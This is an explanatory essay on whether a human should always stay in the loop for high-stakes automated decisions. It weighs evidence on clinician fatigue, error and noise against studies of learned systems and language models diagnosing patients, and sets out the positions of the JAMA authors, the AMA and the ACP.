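# Should a person always remain in the loop? Human involvement in high-stakes automated decisions, and the case that machines outperform tired clinicians

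## What keeping a person in the loop means

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or make a decision before it takes effect, even when a machine could make it alone. Lawmakers and professional bodies often ask for such a person when a mistake could do serious harm. The argument against this in medicine is roughly that clinicians are overworked and make mistakes, some software now makes fewer, and a tired doctor who checks a better machine may make its answers worse. Whether a person should *always* stay in the loop depends on how well each of these claims holds up and on what being "in the loop" means in practice in a hospital.

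Suppose a radiologist eleven hours into a night shift is checking a head CT from the emergency department for fresh bleeding inside the skull. She sees none, but the hospital's software, run on the same images, marks a small region near the back of the skull and gives a high probability of haemorrhage. Missing a real bleed would delay treatment, while acting on a false alarm could put the patient through an unnecessary intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same set-up, a head scan and a tool that scores it for haemorrhage, as a worked example in its framework for human oversight.

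### One scan, three arrangements

Reading this scan is a high-stakes decision, one where an error can deprive a person of life, health, liberty or livelihood. Bail rulings and dismissals from a job also count. The software is a learned system, meaning that its makers fitted its behaviour to data (here, past scans) instead of writing rules for what a bleed looks like.

With a human in the loop, the software's mark on the image has no effect until the radiologist signs a report. She can agree with the mark or overrule it, and the emergency team waits for her either way.

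With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person monitors it and can step in. The software sends its finding straight to the emergency team, who begin to act on it. The radiologist watches a list of the night's results and can stop or correct any of them, but if she is busy with another patient, the finding stands without her review.

An autonomous decision takes effect without a person having reviewed the individual case. For example, an automated report on a scan reaches the emergency team when nobody has looked at the scan.

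Autonomy in this sense describes a single decision rather than the whole system, so the last two arrangements overlap. If a system reports on 400 scans in a night and the supervising radiologist opens 20 of them, the radiologist is on the loop for all 400, but the other 380 reports are autonomous decisions.

The everyday use of these phrases is much looser. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition of "human in the loop", which asks only for human input "at some level", and call it practically meaningless. They find that "on the loop" usually means a person could intervene but need not. They also distinguish two kinds of loop that the metaphor confuses. In an information loop, a person learns what is going on, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" about a project. In a control loop, the person's instructions change what the machine does,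 as when an operator steers a robot remotely. A radiologist who receives a copy of every automated report is in an information loop, but she has control only if she can stop a report before the surgeon acts on it.

Keeping a person in the loop can also mean giving them any of several roles. They may supply information, like the emergency doctor who notes that the patient fell and takes blood thinners. They may decide whether there is a bleed, or review that decision, as a senior radiologist does when auditing the night's reports. They may also answer for the result, to the family or in court. One clinician used to do most of this, which may be why a single phrase covers it all, but a hospital can split the work among several people or give part of it to a machine. If the software decides and a radiologist signs whatever it produces, she may be left with only the responsibility for the result.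 Gaube and colleagues call this the most critical failure of badly designed oversight: people carry the responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and the arrangement gives an illusion of human control.

Review can be effective or nominal. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely or less severe. They say a reviewer can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. A radiologist lacks that understanding with only ten seconds per scan, and lacks control if their corrections arrive after the operation. Review is nominal when a person formally approves decisions but almost never changes an outcome. Wilson and colleagues suspect "humanwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing, when an organisation advertises a human in the loop who has no evident effect on the decisions.

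Counting overrides, the cases where a reviewer replaces the machine's output with their own, is not enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. If the software is right on 995 scans out of 1,000, a perfect reviewer would override it five times, and a reviewer who approves everything would never override it. Their records in the hospital's logs would look almost identical. They differ only on the five scans the software got wrong, and somebody has to find out afterwards which five those were.

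### What it means to err less

The argument depends on who makes fewer errors, and there is more than one way to count them. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the test classifies correctly. These measures can be compared using invented results for 100 head scans, 10 of which show a bleed, from two readers and a useless program that calls every scan clear.

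| Reader | Bleeds found (of 10) | Clear scans cleared (of 90) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 8 | 81 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Software | 9 | 72 | 90% | 80% | 81% |
| Program that calls every scan clear | 0 | 90 | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The useless program has the best accuracy but finds no bleeds. Of the other two, the radiologist is more accurate, but the software misses fewer bleeds. Which of them "errs less" depends on how much worse a missed bleed is than a false alarm. The radiologist makes 2 misses and 9 false alarms, and the software makes 1 miss and 18 false alarms, so the software does less harm only if one miss is worse than nine false alarms. That may well be true for a bleed in the skull, but it would not be for a harmless skin blemish.

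The mix of patients also affects the comparison. If half of the 100 scans showed a bleed, the same two readers, with the same skill, would tie at 85% accuracy. A clinician and a machine can therefore rank differently on a test set to which researchers have added many sick patients than on an ordinary night in the emergency department.

### The argument in four premises

The case against a compulsory human decision needs four premises.

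1. Overworked clinicians err often enough for the errors to matter.
2. A learned system errs less on the same task.
3. A clinician placed over that system does not make it more accurate, and may make it less so.
4. No other reason for a human decision outweighs the accuracy that is lost.

If all four hold for some task, a rule that a clinician must approve every decision in that task costs more than it gives.

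The second premise is not enough on its own, though people often argue as if it were. A weaker reader can still improve a stronger one if they make mistakes on different patients. Suppose the software finds nine of ten bleeds and the radiologist finds eight, including the one the software missed. Combining their readings might then catch all ten. The third premise rules out this kind of improvement, which is surprising because adding a second reader sounds like it can only help.

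Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that when a system is right 99.9% of the time, the doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that the better the system gets, the more likely a correction is to be a mistake. If e is the share of cases the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors the reviewer fixes, and f the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly overrides, then review improves accuracy only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. For example, suppose a reviewer catches half of the system's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. Over 10,000 cases with a system that is 90% accurate, she fixes 500 errors and adds 90. With a system that is 99.9% accurate, she fixes 5 and adds about 100. For this reviewer, review stops improving accuracy when the system's error rate falls to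 just under 2%.

This shows that review can do harm, and roughly when, but not that it does harm in any actual clinic, because c and f may change as the machine improves. A radiologist who has learned that the software is nearly always right may overrule it less often, spoiling fewer good answers but probably also catching fewer bad ones. The net effect has to be measured.

The first three premises are about error rates. The fourth weighs accuracy against things that error rates don't measure, such as trust or having someone to hold responsible, so better data on diagnosis will not settle it alone.

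### The JAMA essay

The strongest current statement of the argument appeared in August 2026 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association: *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their answer is that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians alone, and better care than physicians working with AI, in what they call cognitive medical functions. They name five tasks at which they say generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians:

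- drawing out the medically relevant information from a patient
- establishing a differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms
- choosing the tests that will narrow the list down
- prescribing treatment that follows clinical guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

The list covers much more than naming a disease from a tidy summary. Its first item is collecting information, which many people who accept machine diagnosis still expect a doctor to do.

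The essay's third premise is that hybrid care, with humans "in (or on) the loop" to correct the AI's errors, is likely to worsen the AI's performance. Moving the physician from "in" the loop to "on" it would therefore not meet the objection. The essay relies here mainly on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that paired people with AI and, for the five tasks, on studies published since January 2024.

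Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare machines with physicians in general, whether rested or tired. Their reply to Wachter's criticism of the essay, which he published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), supports the first premise with an estimate of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, without referring to fatigue. If fatigue raises that number, it strengthens their case, but their case does not depend on it. The reply treats the fourth premise as an open question, whether the value of what else physicians contribute will "outweigh losses in accuracy from keeping physicians involved". Emanuel and Baker-Butler think it will not, because physicians' mistakes kill people.

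Emanuel and his co-authors make a narrower forecast than their title may suggest. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for real-world use in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as quoted in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and the headline of Emanuel's follow-up article in September 2026 refers only to "some medical tasks". Their forecast leaves surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures to people. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to AI or better, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

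They make one more exception, for radiology, which covers the scan at the start. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarises the essay as holding that radiology works best when AI and physicians collaborate, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. So even the most prominent advocates of autonomous medical AI would keep radiologists involved for now.

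Two of the four authors stand to gain if the thesis is right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI, and his father, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. According to Southwick, Neal Khosla has written that he founded Curai to prove that AI could outperform humans at medicine's core cognitive work. These interests don't make the cited studies wrong, and anyone can read those studies, but they matter more for judgements about which studies to count. Epocrates notes that the authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT, while several of the models behind their own favourable results have since been superseded too. That choice can fairly be defended, because if older models already outperform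 clinicians, newer ones should do so by more, but readers would rather see it made by people without a stake in it.

### The physicians' organisations

The American Medical Association (AMA), which brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies, takes the opposite view. "Physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in the week that the essay appeared. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA had adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Whyte said then that "there must always be transparency, accountability, and meaningful physician oversight", whether AI helps with a clinical decision or an insurance review. In the same policies, the AMA opposed letting autonomous or semi-autonomous systems replace physicians in insurance coverage reviews.

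Later AMA documents leave more room for automation. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including human connection and clinical judgment, but adds that the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today. In October 2026, the AMA released a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that its central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". The framework allows oversight to change as the evidence does, and describes that oversight as "human or institutional". This is hard to reconcile with the June language unless "meaningful physician oversight" can mean monitoring a system without approving each case.

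The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine doctors, holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making" (ACP, 2024). *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, the full position paper (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), grants that AI tools may outperform clinicians in some instances. It holds that a physician's training and observations must remain central anyway, because bad data can produce bad advice that misleads the doctor. It also warns that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, experts as much as beginners, and that training mostly does not help. If that is right, keeping a physician in charge is a weaker safeguard than the position assumes. The ACP nonetheless kept its position in a new ethics paper in August 2026, which, according to Psychiatric Times (2026), again treats AI as "augmented"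 intelligence and adds that AI cannot itself be accountable.

Much of this opposition is to the fourth premise. Whyte told Axios that running a diagnostic test alone is not practising medicine, and a person who thinks so can accept every accuracy figure in the essay and still want a doctor. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, whose book *A Giant Leap* the essay is meant to rebut, takes nearly that position. He accepts that AI will often beat doctors when somebody gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he complains that Emanuel and his co-authors give too little weight to the rest of what physicians do, and to the chance that patients will continue to value it.

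Other critics dispute the second premise. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, points out that most of the studies measure separate steps of care, and that doing better on one step does not always improve patients' outcomes. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI aid improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans without reducing treatment failures. Clinicians were using the AI in that trial, so it is weak evidence about AI on its own. Ranji's general point still counts against any comparison that measures diagnosis but not what happens to patients afterwards.

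### What "always" commits one to

"A person should always remain in the loop" is a universal claim, so one high-stakes task for which all four premises hold would be enough to refute it. That would not show that people should leave the loop for other tasks, just as the case for keeping a radiologist involved in reading head scans would not show that a doctor must sign off on every insulin dose.

People can oversee a system without reviewing each case. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the results over many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned when its performance drifts. A hospital could drop real-time oversight for some kinds of scan and keep systemic oversight for all of them.

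Defenders of "always" must therefore find at least one premise that fails for each high-stakes task, and must expect it to keep failing as the systems improve. The case for replacing the radiologist requires all four premises to hold for head scans read at night in a hospital like hers, and Emanuel and his co-authors say there is not yet enough evidence for the second.

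## How fatigue and overload affect clinicians' decisions

The radiologist eleven hours into her night shift could miss the bleed for several reasons, and lack of sleep is only one of them. The first premise, that overworked clinicians err often enough for the errors to matter, covers at least six different problems:

- Sleep loss means that she has been awake too long, or has slept too little all week.
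- Decision fatigue is a decline in the quality of choices after a long run of them. She starts to pick whatever is easiest or safest.
- A vigilance decrement is a drop in the detection of rare signals as time on a task goes on. After 200 normal scans, she overlooks the abnormal one.
- Excess workload means that she has too many patients to give each one enough time, however well she slept.
- Burnout is a lasting exhaustion and detachment from work that a night's sleep does not cure.
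- Noise is unwanted variation in judgement. Two experts, or one expert on two different days, judge the same scan differently.

Researchers have tested most of these separately, with very different results.

### How often clinicians err

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's figure of about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year is hard to check, because counting wrong diagnoses requires knowing the right ones. Errors are easier to count in breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used records of 1,069,566 women in England who had a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and symptoms revealed it in another 2,046 within three years, so screening caught about 81% of the known cancers. The readers' true miss rate was probably below 19%, because some of the other tumours grew after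 the X-ray.

The same paper estimates that experts miss breast cancer in 90,000 women a year across Europe, Australasia and North America. The estimate comes from multiplying the more than 60 million women screened by published miss rates of 0.07% to 0.15%. The 90,000 matches the highest rate, and the lowest would give about 42,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a 2013 review's estimate that diagnostic errors of all kinds cause 80,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure is old and counts only deaths, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 12 million.

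Even the lower figures are large enough to matter. They do not show how many of the errors come from overwork.

### Long shifts and lost sleep

Sleep loss harms performance on tests. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which residents (doctors in specialist training) scored 1.5 standard deviations lower on many kinds of tests after less than 30 hours awake. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop would put an average resident at about the 7th percentile of rested residents.

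Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, looked for the same effect on real patients in two intensive care units at one Boston hospital. Interns (first-year residents) worked a traditional schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more in one unit, and shifts of about 16 hours in the other. The researchers randomised which schedule each intern worked in which unit. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record errors, and two other physicians rated each error without knowing the intern's schedule. An error was serious if it harmed a patient or had substantial potential to do so.

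The interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the shorter one. Serious diagnostic errors fell proportionally much more, from 18.6 to 3.3. That 5.6-fold difference is often repeated, and *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* wrongly applies it to medical errors in general. The ratio is also based on small numbers, because the rates imply only about 24 diagnostic errors on the traditional schedule and 3 on the shorter one. Preventable injuries to patients did not differ significantly between the schedules, but the trial was far too small to settle the question, with an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the injuries that involved interns.

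Surveys reach many more doctors. In *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures*, Barger and colleagues asked interns across the United States every month about their mistakes and any harm they caused patients. According to the commentary *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, interns reported more fatigue-related harm when they worked extended shifts, even only one to four a month. *Burnout and fatigue amongst internal medicine residents* describes an eight-year survey of more than 4,800 senior residents, in which the risk of self-reported error rose once they worked more than 48 hours a week and doubled above 60. Both surveys relied on doctors to judge their own errors, and a resident who already thinks long shifts are dangerous may be quicker to blame one for a mistake.

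Two large trials then found that limiting first-year residents' shifts to 16 hours had no effect on patient deaths. Both compared US training programmes that kept the limit with programmes that could set longer shifts. The FIRST trial, which covered surgery, also found no effect on serious complications. The iCOMPARE trial covered 63 internal medicine programmes, as NEJM Journal Watch describes. In 2017, after FIRST, the body that accredits US residency programmes again allowed first-year residents to work shifts of 24 to 28 hours.

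These results are weaker evidence than they look. Many people care for a hospital patient, and a colleague can catch an intern's mistake before the patient dies, so death rates may barely change even when interns err more. The researchers who ran the 2004 trial add that iCOMPARE was probably too small, and that FIRST did not record how many patients each resident had. They had a positive result of their own to defend, but their next trial showed why the number of patients per resident matters.

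Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) ran that trial, known as ROSTERS, in six children's intensive care units and reported it in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*. In each unit, they collected data for eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and for eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order. On the schedule with shorter shifts, residents slept almost four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness, but they made serious errors more often, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days against 79.0. After adjustment for differences between sites and periods, the risk of serious errors was 53% higher.

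| | 2004, long shifts | 2004, shorter shifts | ROSTERS, long shifts | ROSTERS, shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 77–81 (scheduled) | 60–63 (scheduled) | 68.4 (average) | 61.9 (average) |
| Staffing | 3 interns | 4 interns | 6.7 patients per resident | 8.8 patients per resident |
| Serious errors by these doctors per 1,000 patient-days | 136.0 | 100.1 | 79.0 | 97.1 |

Staffing is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two trials. In the 2004 trial, the hospital added a fourth intern when it shortened the shifts, so the interns' total scheduled hours stayed about the same. In ROSTERS, each site made its own arrangements, and the number of patients per resident rose by nearly a third. The three sites where residents already had the most patients got worse on the shorter schedule, while the site where they had the fewest improved. Residents also handed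 off patients more often on the shorter schedule, which can lose information, but this happened at all six sites and only three got worse.

The statistics do not prove that workload was the cause. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per resident, the shorter schedule appeared to cut serious errors by 46%. When they sorted the same workload figures into four groups, the estimated reduction was 26%, and with three groups, the estimate was a 32% increase. This is weak evidence because the direction of the result depends on the grouping, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

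Still, the two trials together make it hard to treat "overworked" as one condition. The ROSTERS residents were better rested but had more to do, and they made more mistakes. If a hospital shortens shifts without hiring anyone, it may only replace fatigue with a heavier workload. Shorter shifts may not relieve burnout either. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, a systematic review, includes a randomised trial by Parshuram and colleagues that found no significant difference in burnout between schedules.

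### Many decisions in a row

Few clinicians work 24 hours at a stretch, but most make dozens of decisions a day. If decision fatigue is real, it could affect an ordinary afternoon clinic.

Much of the evidence that fatigue affects clinicians' decisions comes from comparing decisions made at different times of day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes a 2014 finding by Linder and colleagues that primary care doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as a shift went on. The proposed explanation is that writing a prescription takes less effort than explaining why the patient does not need one. Persson and colleagues found a similar pattern at an orthopaedic clinic, where doctors scheduled surgery for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day shift and about 20% of the last.

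Such findings are hard to interpret because the patients may change during the day as well as the doctor. People who come in at five o'clock may be sicker than those who come at nine, or may have waited until after work because their problem was minor. Prescribing also doesn't always rise as the day goes on. *Determinants of antibiotic prescriptions in a large cohort of children* found that children seen on night shifts in the emergency department had lower odds of getting antibiotics. In Norwegian out-of-hours services, prescribing went up during busy sessions, which suggests that the cause is workload more than a long run of decisions.

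Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* by studying nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just arrived, and calls go to both groups more or less at random. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the second had worked for about half an hour and taken 4. Any difference in their ratings should therefore come from the nurses rather than the callers.

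The researchers fixed their predictions and methods before seeing the data. They expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, as the safe choice, and to fall back more often on their own usual rating for that type of call. Neither happened to any meaningful degree. In 9,648 calls from the overlap period, tired nurses' urgency ratings were higher by 0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that just included zero. A second comparison of calls before and after breaks found small differences in the opposite direction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

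A study that used only the time of each call could have wrongly found decision fatigue in the same records. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think a more likely cause than tiredness is that different people call at different hours, for example when their local clinic is closed.

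This is strong evidence against a large, general effect, but it has limits. The study measured which ratings the nurses chose, not whether they were right. If a tired nurse rated some callers too high and others too low, her average might not change. The nurses also used software that guided them through the symptoms, and most non-night shifts lasted six to eight hours. A doctor working without such software in the twentieth hour of a shift could do worse.

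### The hungry judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from law. Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole boards were much more likely to release prisoners whose cases they heard in the morning or just after a food break. They argued that the order of cases was close to random, and that tired judges made the easy, safe decision to keep the prisoner in jail.

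According to Andersson and colleagues, critics mainly argued that the effect was probably overestimated. The order of cases matters a great deal because, if prisoners with weak cases tended to come up just before a break, release rates would fall towards the break and recover after it even if the judges never tired. An unpublished attempt to repeat the finding confirmed it but indicated a weaker effect. Later studies of other courts have had mixed results.

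Chatziathanasiou argued in 2022 that the hungry judges finding should not motivate the use of AI in law. The dispute over the numbers is one good reason to agree. Another is that the original numbers would not justify using AI even if they were right. If judges are harsher before lunch, a court can schedule more breaks or hear fewer cases in a session. The case for using a machine would depend on how well it decides parole, which the study of judges did not measure.

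### Watching for rare signs

Radiology seems likely to produce a vigilance decrement, since most scans are normal and the important ones are rare. Psychologists first saw the effect in radar operators in the Second World War, who spotted fewer submarines after about half an hour on watch. Many laboratory experiments have reproduced it since.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether fatigue affects breast screening. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, typically in batches of about 35 women. If readers tire towards the end of a batch, both are most tired when they examine the same women's mammograms. The researchers had the two readers work through some batches in opposite orders, so that a fresh reader would see every case that a tired one might miss. The trial covered nearly 1.2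 million women at 46 centres. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order, which is no real difference.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so it may have ended before vigilance had time to drop. The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used data from the same trial to follow readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. The share of cancers they caught did not fall. They also got faster, from an average of 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms.

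Norwegian radiologists did find slightly fewer cancers as a session went on. Over their first 100 cases, the number found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000. Radiologists in both countries seem to have become more reluctant to recall women during a session. This led to no detectable drop in cancers found in England, but in Norway one more cancer was missed for every 50 false alarms avoided. Some of the Norwegian decline may have another cause, such as radiologists putting difficult cases aside for later.

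Radar operators fade and mammogram readers do not, perhaps because a radar blip disappears while a mammogram stays up until the reader has finished with it. Mammogram readers can also decide when to take a break. The radiologist with the head scan can look at the image for as long as needed, but probably cannot choose when to rest, because emergency patients arrive at unpredictable times. The English results are encouraging about long reading sessions, but they do not measure performance at five in the morning after a night without sleep.

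### Experts who disagree when nobody is tired

The screening trial also gives a good measure of noise. The two readers disagreed about whether to recall a woman in about 3.5% of cases, or some 41,000 women, nearly four times the number in whom screening found cancer. Independent readers may disagree more often, since at 30 of the 46 centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

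Individual readers were also more likely to recall a woman for further tests at the start of a session than at the end, even when the researchers reversed the order of the cases. A woman's chance of a false alarm therefore depended partly on where her X-ray fell in the queue. Readers raised more false alarms when they were fresh, so more rest would not have solved this.

The Swedish nurses also differed in how often they gave calls the top urgency rating, from 11.5% of calls for a nurse at the 25th percentile to 19.5% for one at the 75th. That gap partly reflects who worked nights, when calls tended to be more urgent, and partly how individual nurses approach a case.

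Noise is arguably a better reason to consider automation than fatigue. A fixed image-reading program gives the same scan the same score at noon and at midnight. But if the program cannot recognise a certain kind of bleed, it will miss that bleed every time, whereas one of two human readers might catch it.

### What automation has to beat

In the 2004 trial, the shorter schedule gave interns nearly an hour more sleep a day but removed only about a quarter of their serious errors. The claim that clinicians err is thus much broader, and better supported, than the claim that they err because they are tired.

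An argument for automation can start from either claim but needs different evidence for each. If tiredness is the problem, a hospital can instead shorten shifts and hire enough people to cover them, as the Boston units did with a fourth intern. Tiredness would also justify automating only the decisions that tired people make. It would support automated head scan reports at five in the morning but not at ten, when a rested radiologist is at her desk.

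A second reader is the obvious alternative for errors that rest does not fix. English screening centres send every disagreement between readers to a third reader or a group, so a cancer that one reader missed has another chance of being caught. The second reader could also be a machine.

Some errors can be reduced without adding staff or using a machine. *Evaluation of Multisite Programmatic Bundle to Reduce Unnecessary Antibiotic Prescribing* describes a programme to discourage needless antibiotics for respiratory infections. Prescriptions in the targeted group fell by 48.4%, which meant about 7,300 fewer unnecessary courses. The study compared periods before and after the programme and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. The programme targeted a behaviour that Linder and colleagues had linked to tired doctors, and it left the prescribing decisions to doctors.

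These remedies cost money, and some require staff a hospital cannot find, such as a second night radiologist in a small town. Having a tired clinician check a machine's output does not avoid the problem, because fatigue can affect the review too. The fair comparison is between the machine and the best staffing the same hospital could provide at a similar cost. In a large teaching hospital, that may be a rested radiologist with a colleague to consult. In a hospital with only one radiologist on call all night, it may be that exhausted radiologist, whom a machine could more easily outperform.

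## How learned systems compare with clinicians at diagnosis

The second premise of the case for automation is that a learned system makes fewer errors than a clinician on the same task. Psychologists were already testing versions of this claim in the 1940s, when they compared clinicians with formulas that a clerk could work out by hand.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method, an expert reviews the person's test scores, history and perhaps interview notes, then forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a fixed formula combines the facts, for example by adding up points, with weights taken from the records of earlier cases. Meehl gathered about 20 studies that used both methods to predict the same outcome, such as whether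 a student would succeed, a parolee would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The experts' experience made no difference to this, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material. The most common result was a tie, although people often cite the meta-analysis as proof that formulas beat experts. When the two are equally accurate, the formula still has the advantage of being cheaper.

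Many of these studies did not examine diagnosis, where formulas have a weaker record. The few studies that compare diagnostic prediction rules with doctors' judgement rarely find the rule superior. Usually one misses fewer sick people and the other clears more healthy ones, because they use different thresholds for calling someone ill.

Consistency explains much of the formulas' success. Suppose an expert's judgements follow a sound rule, plus some random variation from day to day. If the rule alone correlates with the truth at 0.50, her judgements correlate with the truth at 0.50 × √r, where r is the correlation between her judgements of the same cases on two different days. If r is 0.64, her accuracy falls to 0.40. A formula that applied her rule the same way every time would restore it to 0.50 without any extra knowledge. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the judgements of clinical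 psychologists, and most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated.

Meehl also described how a formula can fail. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the person should overrule it. A formula's advantage therefore depends on the formula and the person having the same relevant facts, which is worth checking in every later comparison.

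The argument from consistency applies only partly to today's language models because, unlike Meehl's formulas, they can give different answers to the same question. If they diagnose better than doctors, the main reason is probably something else, such as how much medicine they have learned.

### Emergency patients in Boston

The strongest recent comparison on real patients is Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026). They randomly selected 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and took the text of each patient's record at triage, at the emergency physician's first assessment, and at admission to a ward or intensive care.

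At each moment, OpenAI's language model o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses, using only text. Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it, and the number of patients this implies.

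| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| First assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better physician. Its overall advantage was statistically significant at triage and at the first assessment. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients, less than the seven-patient difference between the two physicians. With only two physicians, a different pair could have produced a noticeably different gap. Neither was an emergency physician, although the cases came from an emergency department.

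The scoring was noisy, with the two judges giving a list the same score only 54% of the time. One judge could not tell whether a person or a machine had written the list in 83.6% of cases and guessed correctly in 15.2%, so apparently nearly all of this judge's guesses were right. The other almost never guessed. The first judge's scores could therefore be slightly biased, but probably not enough to explain a gap of nine patients.

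Brodeur and colleagues also ran five experiments on written cases, mostly with an earlier preview version of o1. The results were less uniform than the paper's abstract, which reports that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources such as internet searches. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% against 74%, but with so few cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers found no significant advantage over physicians on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the conditions a doctor must consider at triage because missing them is most dangerous, though this test was also small.

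OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, the same month that the first version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), appeared. The model was already old by the time Science published the study, in a version that dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract. Newer models would probably do better, as the researchers expect. The study therefore better supports claims about how the technology will develop than claims about any product a hospital might buy now.

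### Simulated patients

When diagnosing a patient, a doctor usually asks questions, orders tests and changes her mind along the way, rather than listing possible diagnoses from a finished record. Researchers have built simulations to test whether a machine can do the same.

MIRA, an AI agent developed at TU Dresden, Heidelberg University and other institutions, works inside a simulated hospital record system. It takes a history, orders blood tests and scans, interprets the results and writes a treatment plan, choosing from more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The cases came from real emergency patients in a public database, and a second AI agent played each patient using only information from the medical record. The researchers scored MIRA's diagnoses against those recorded in the database.

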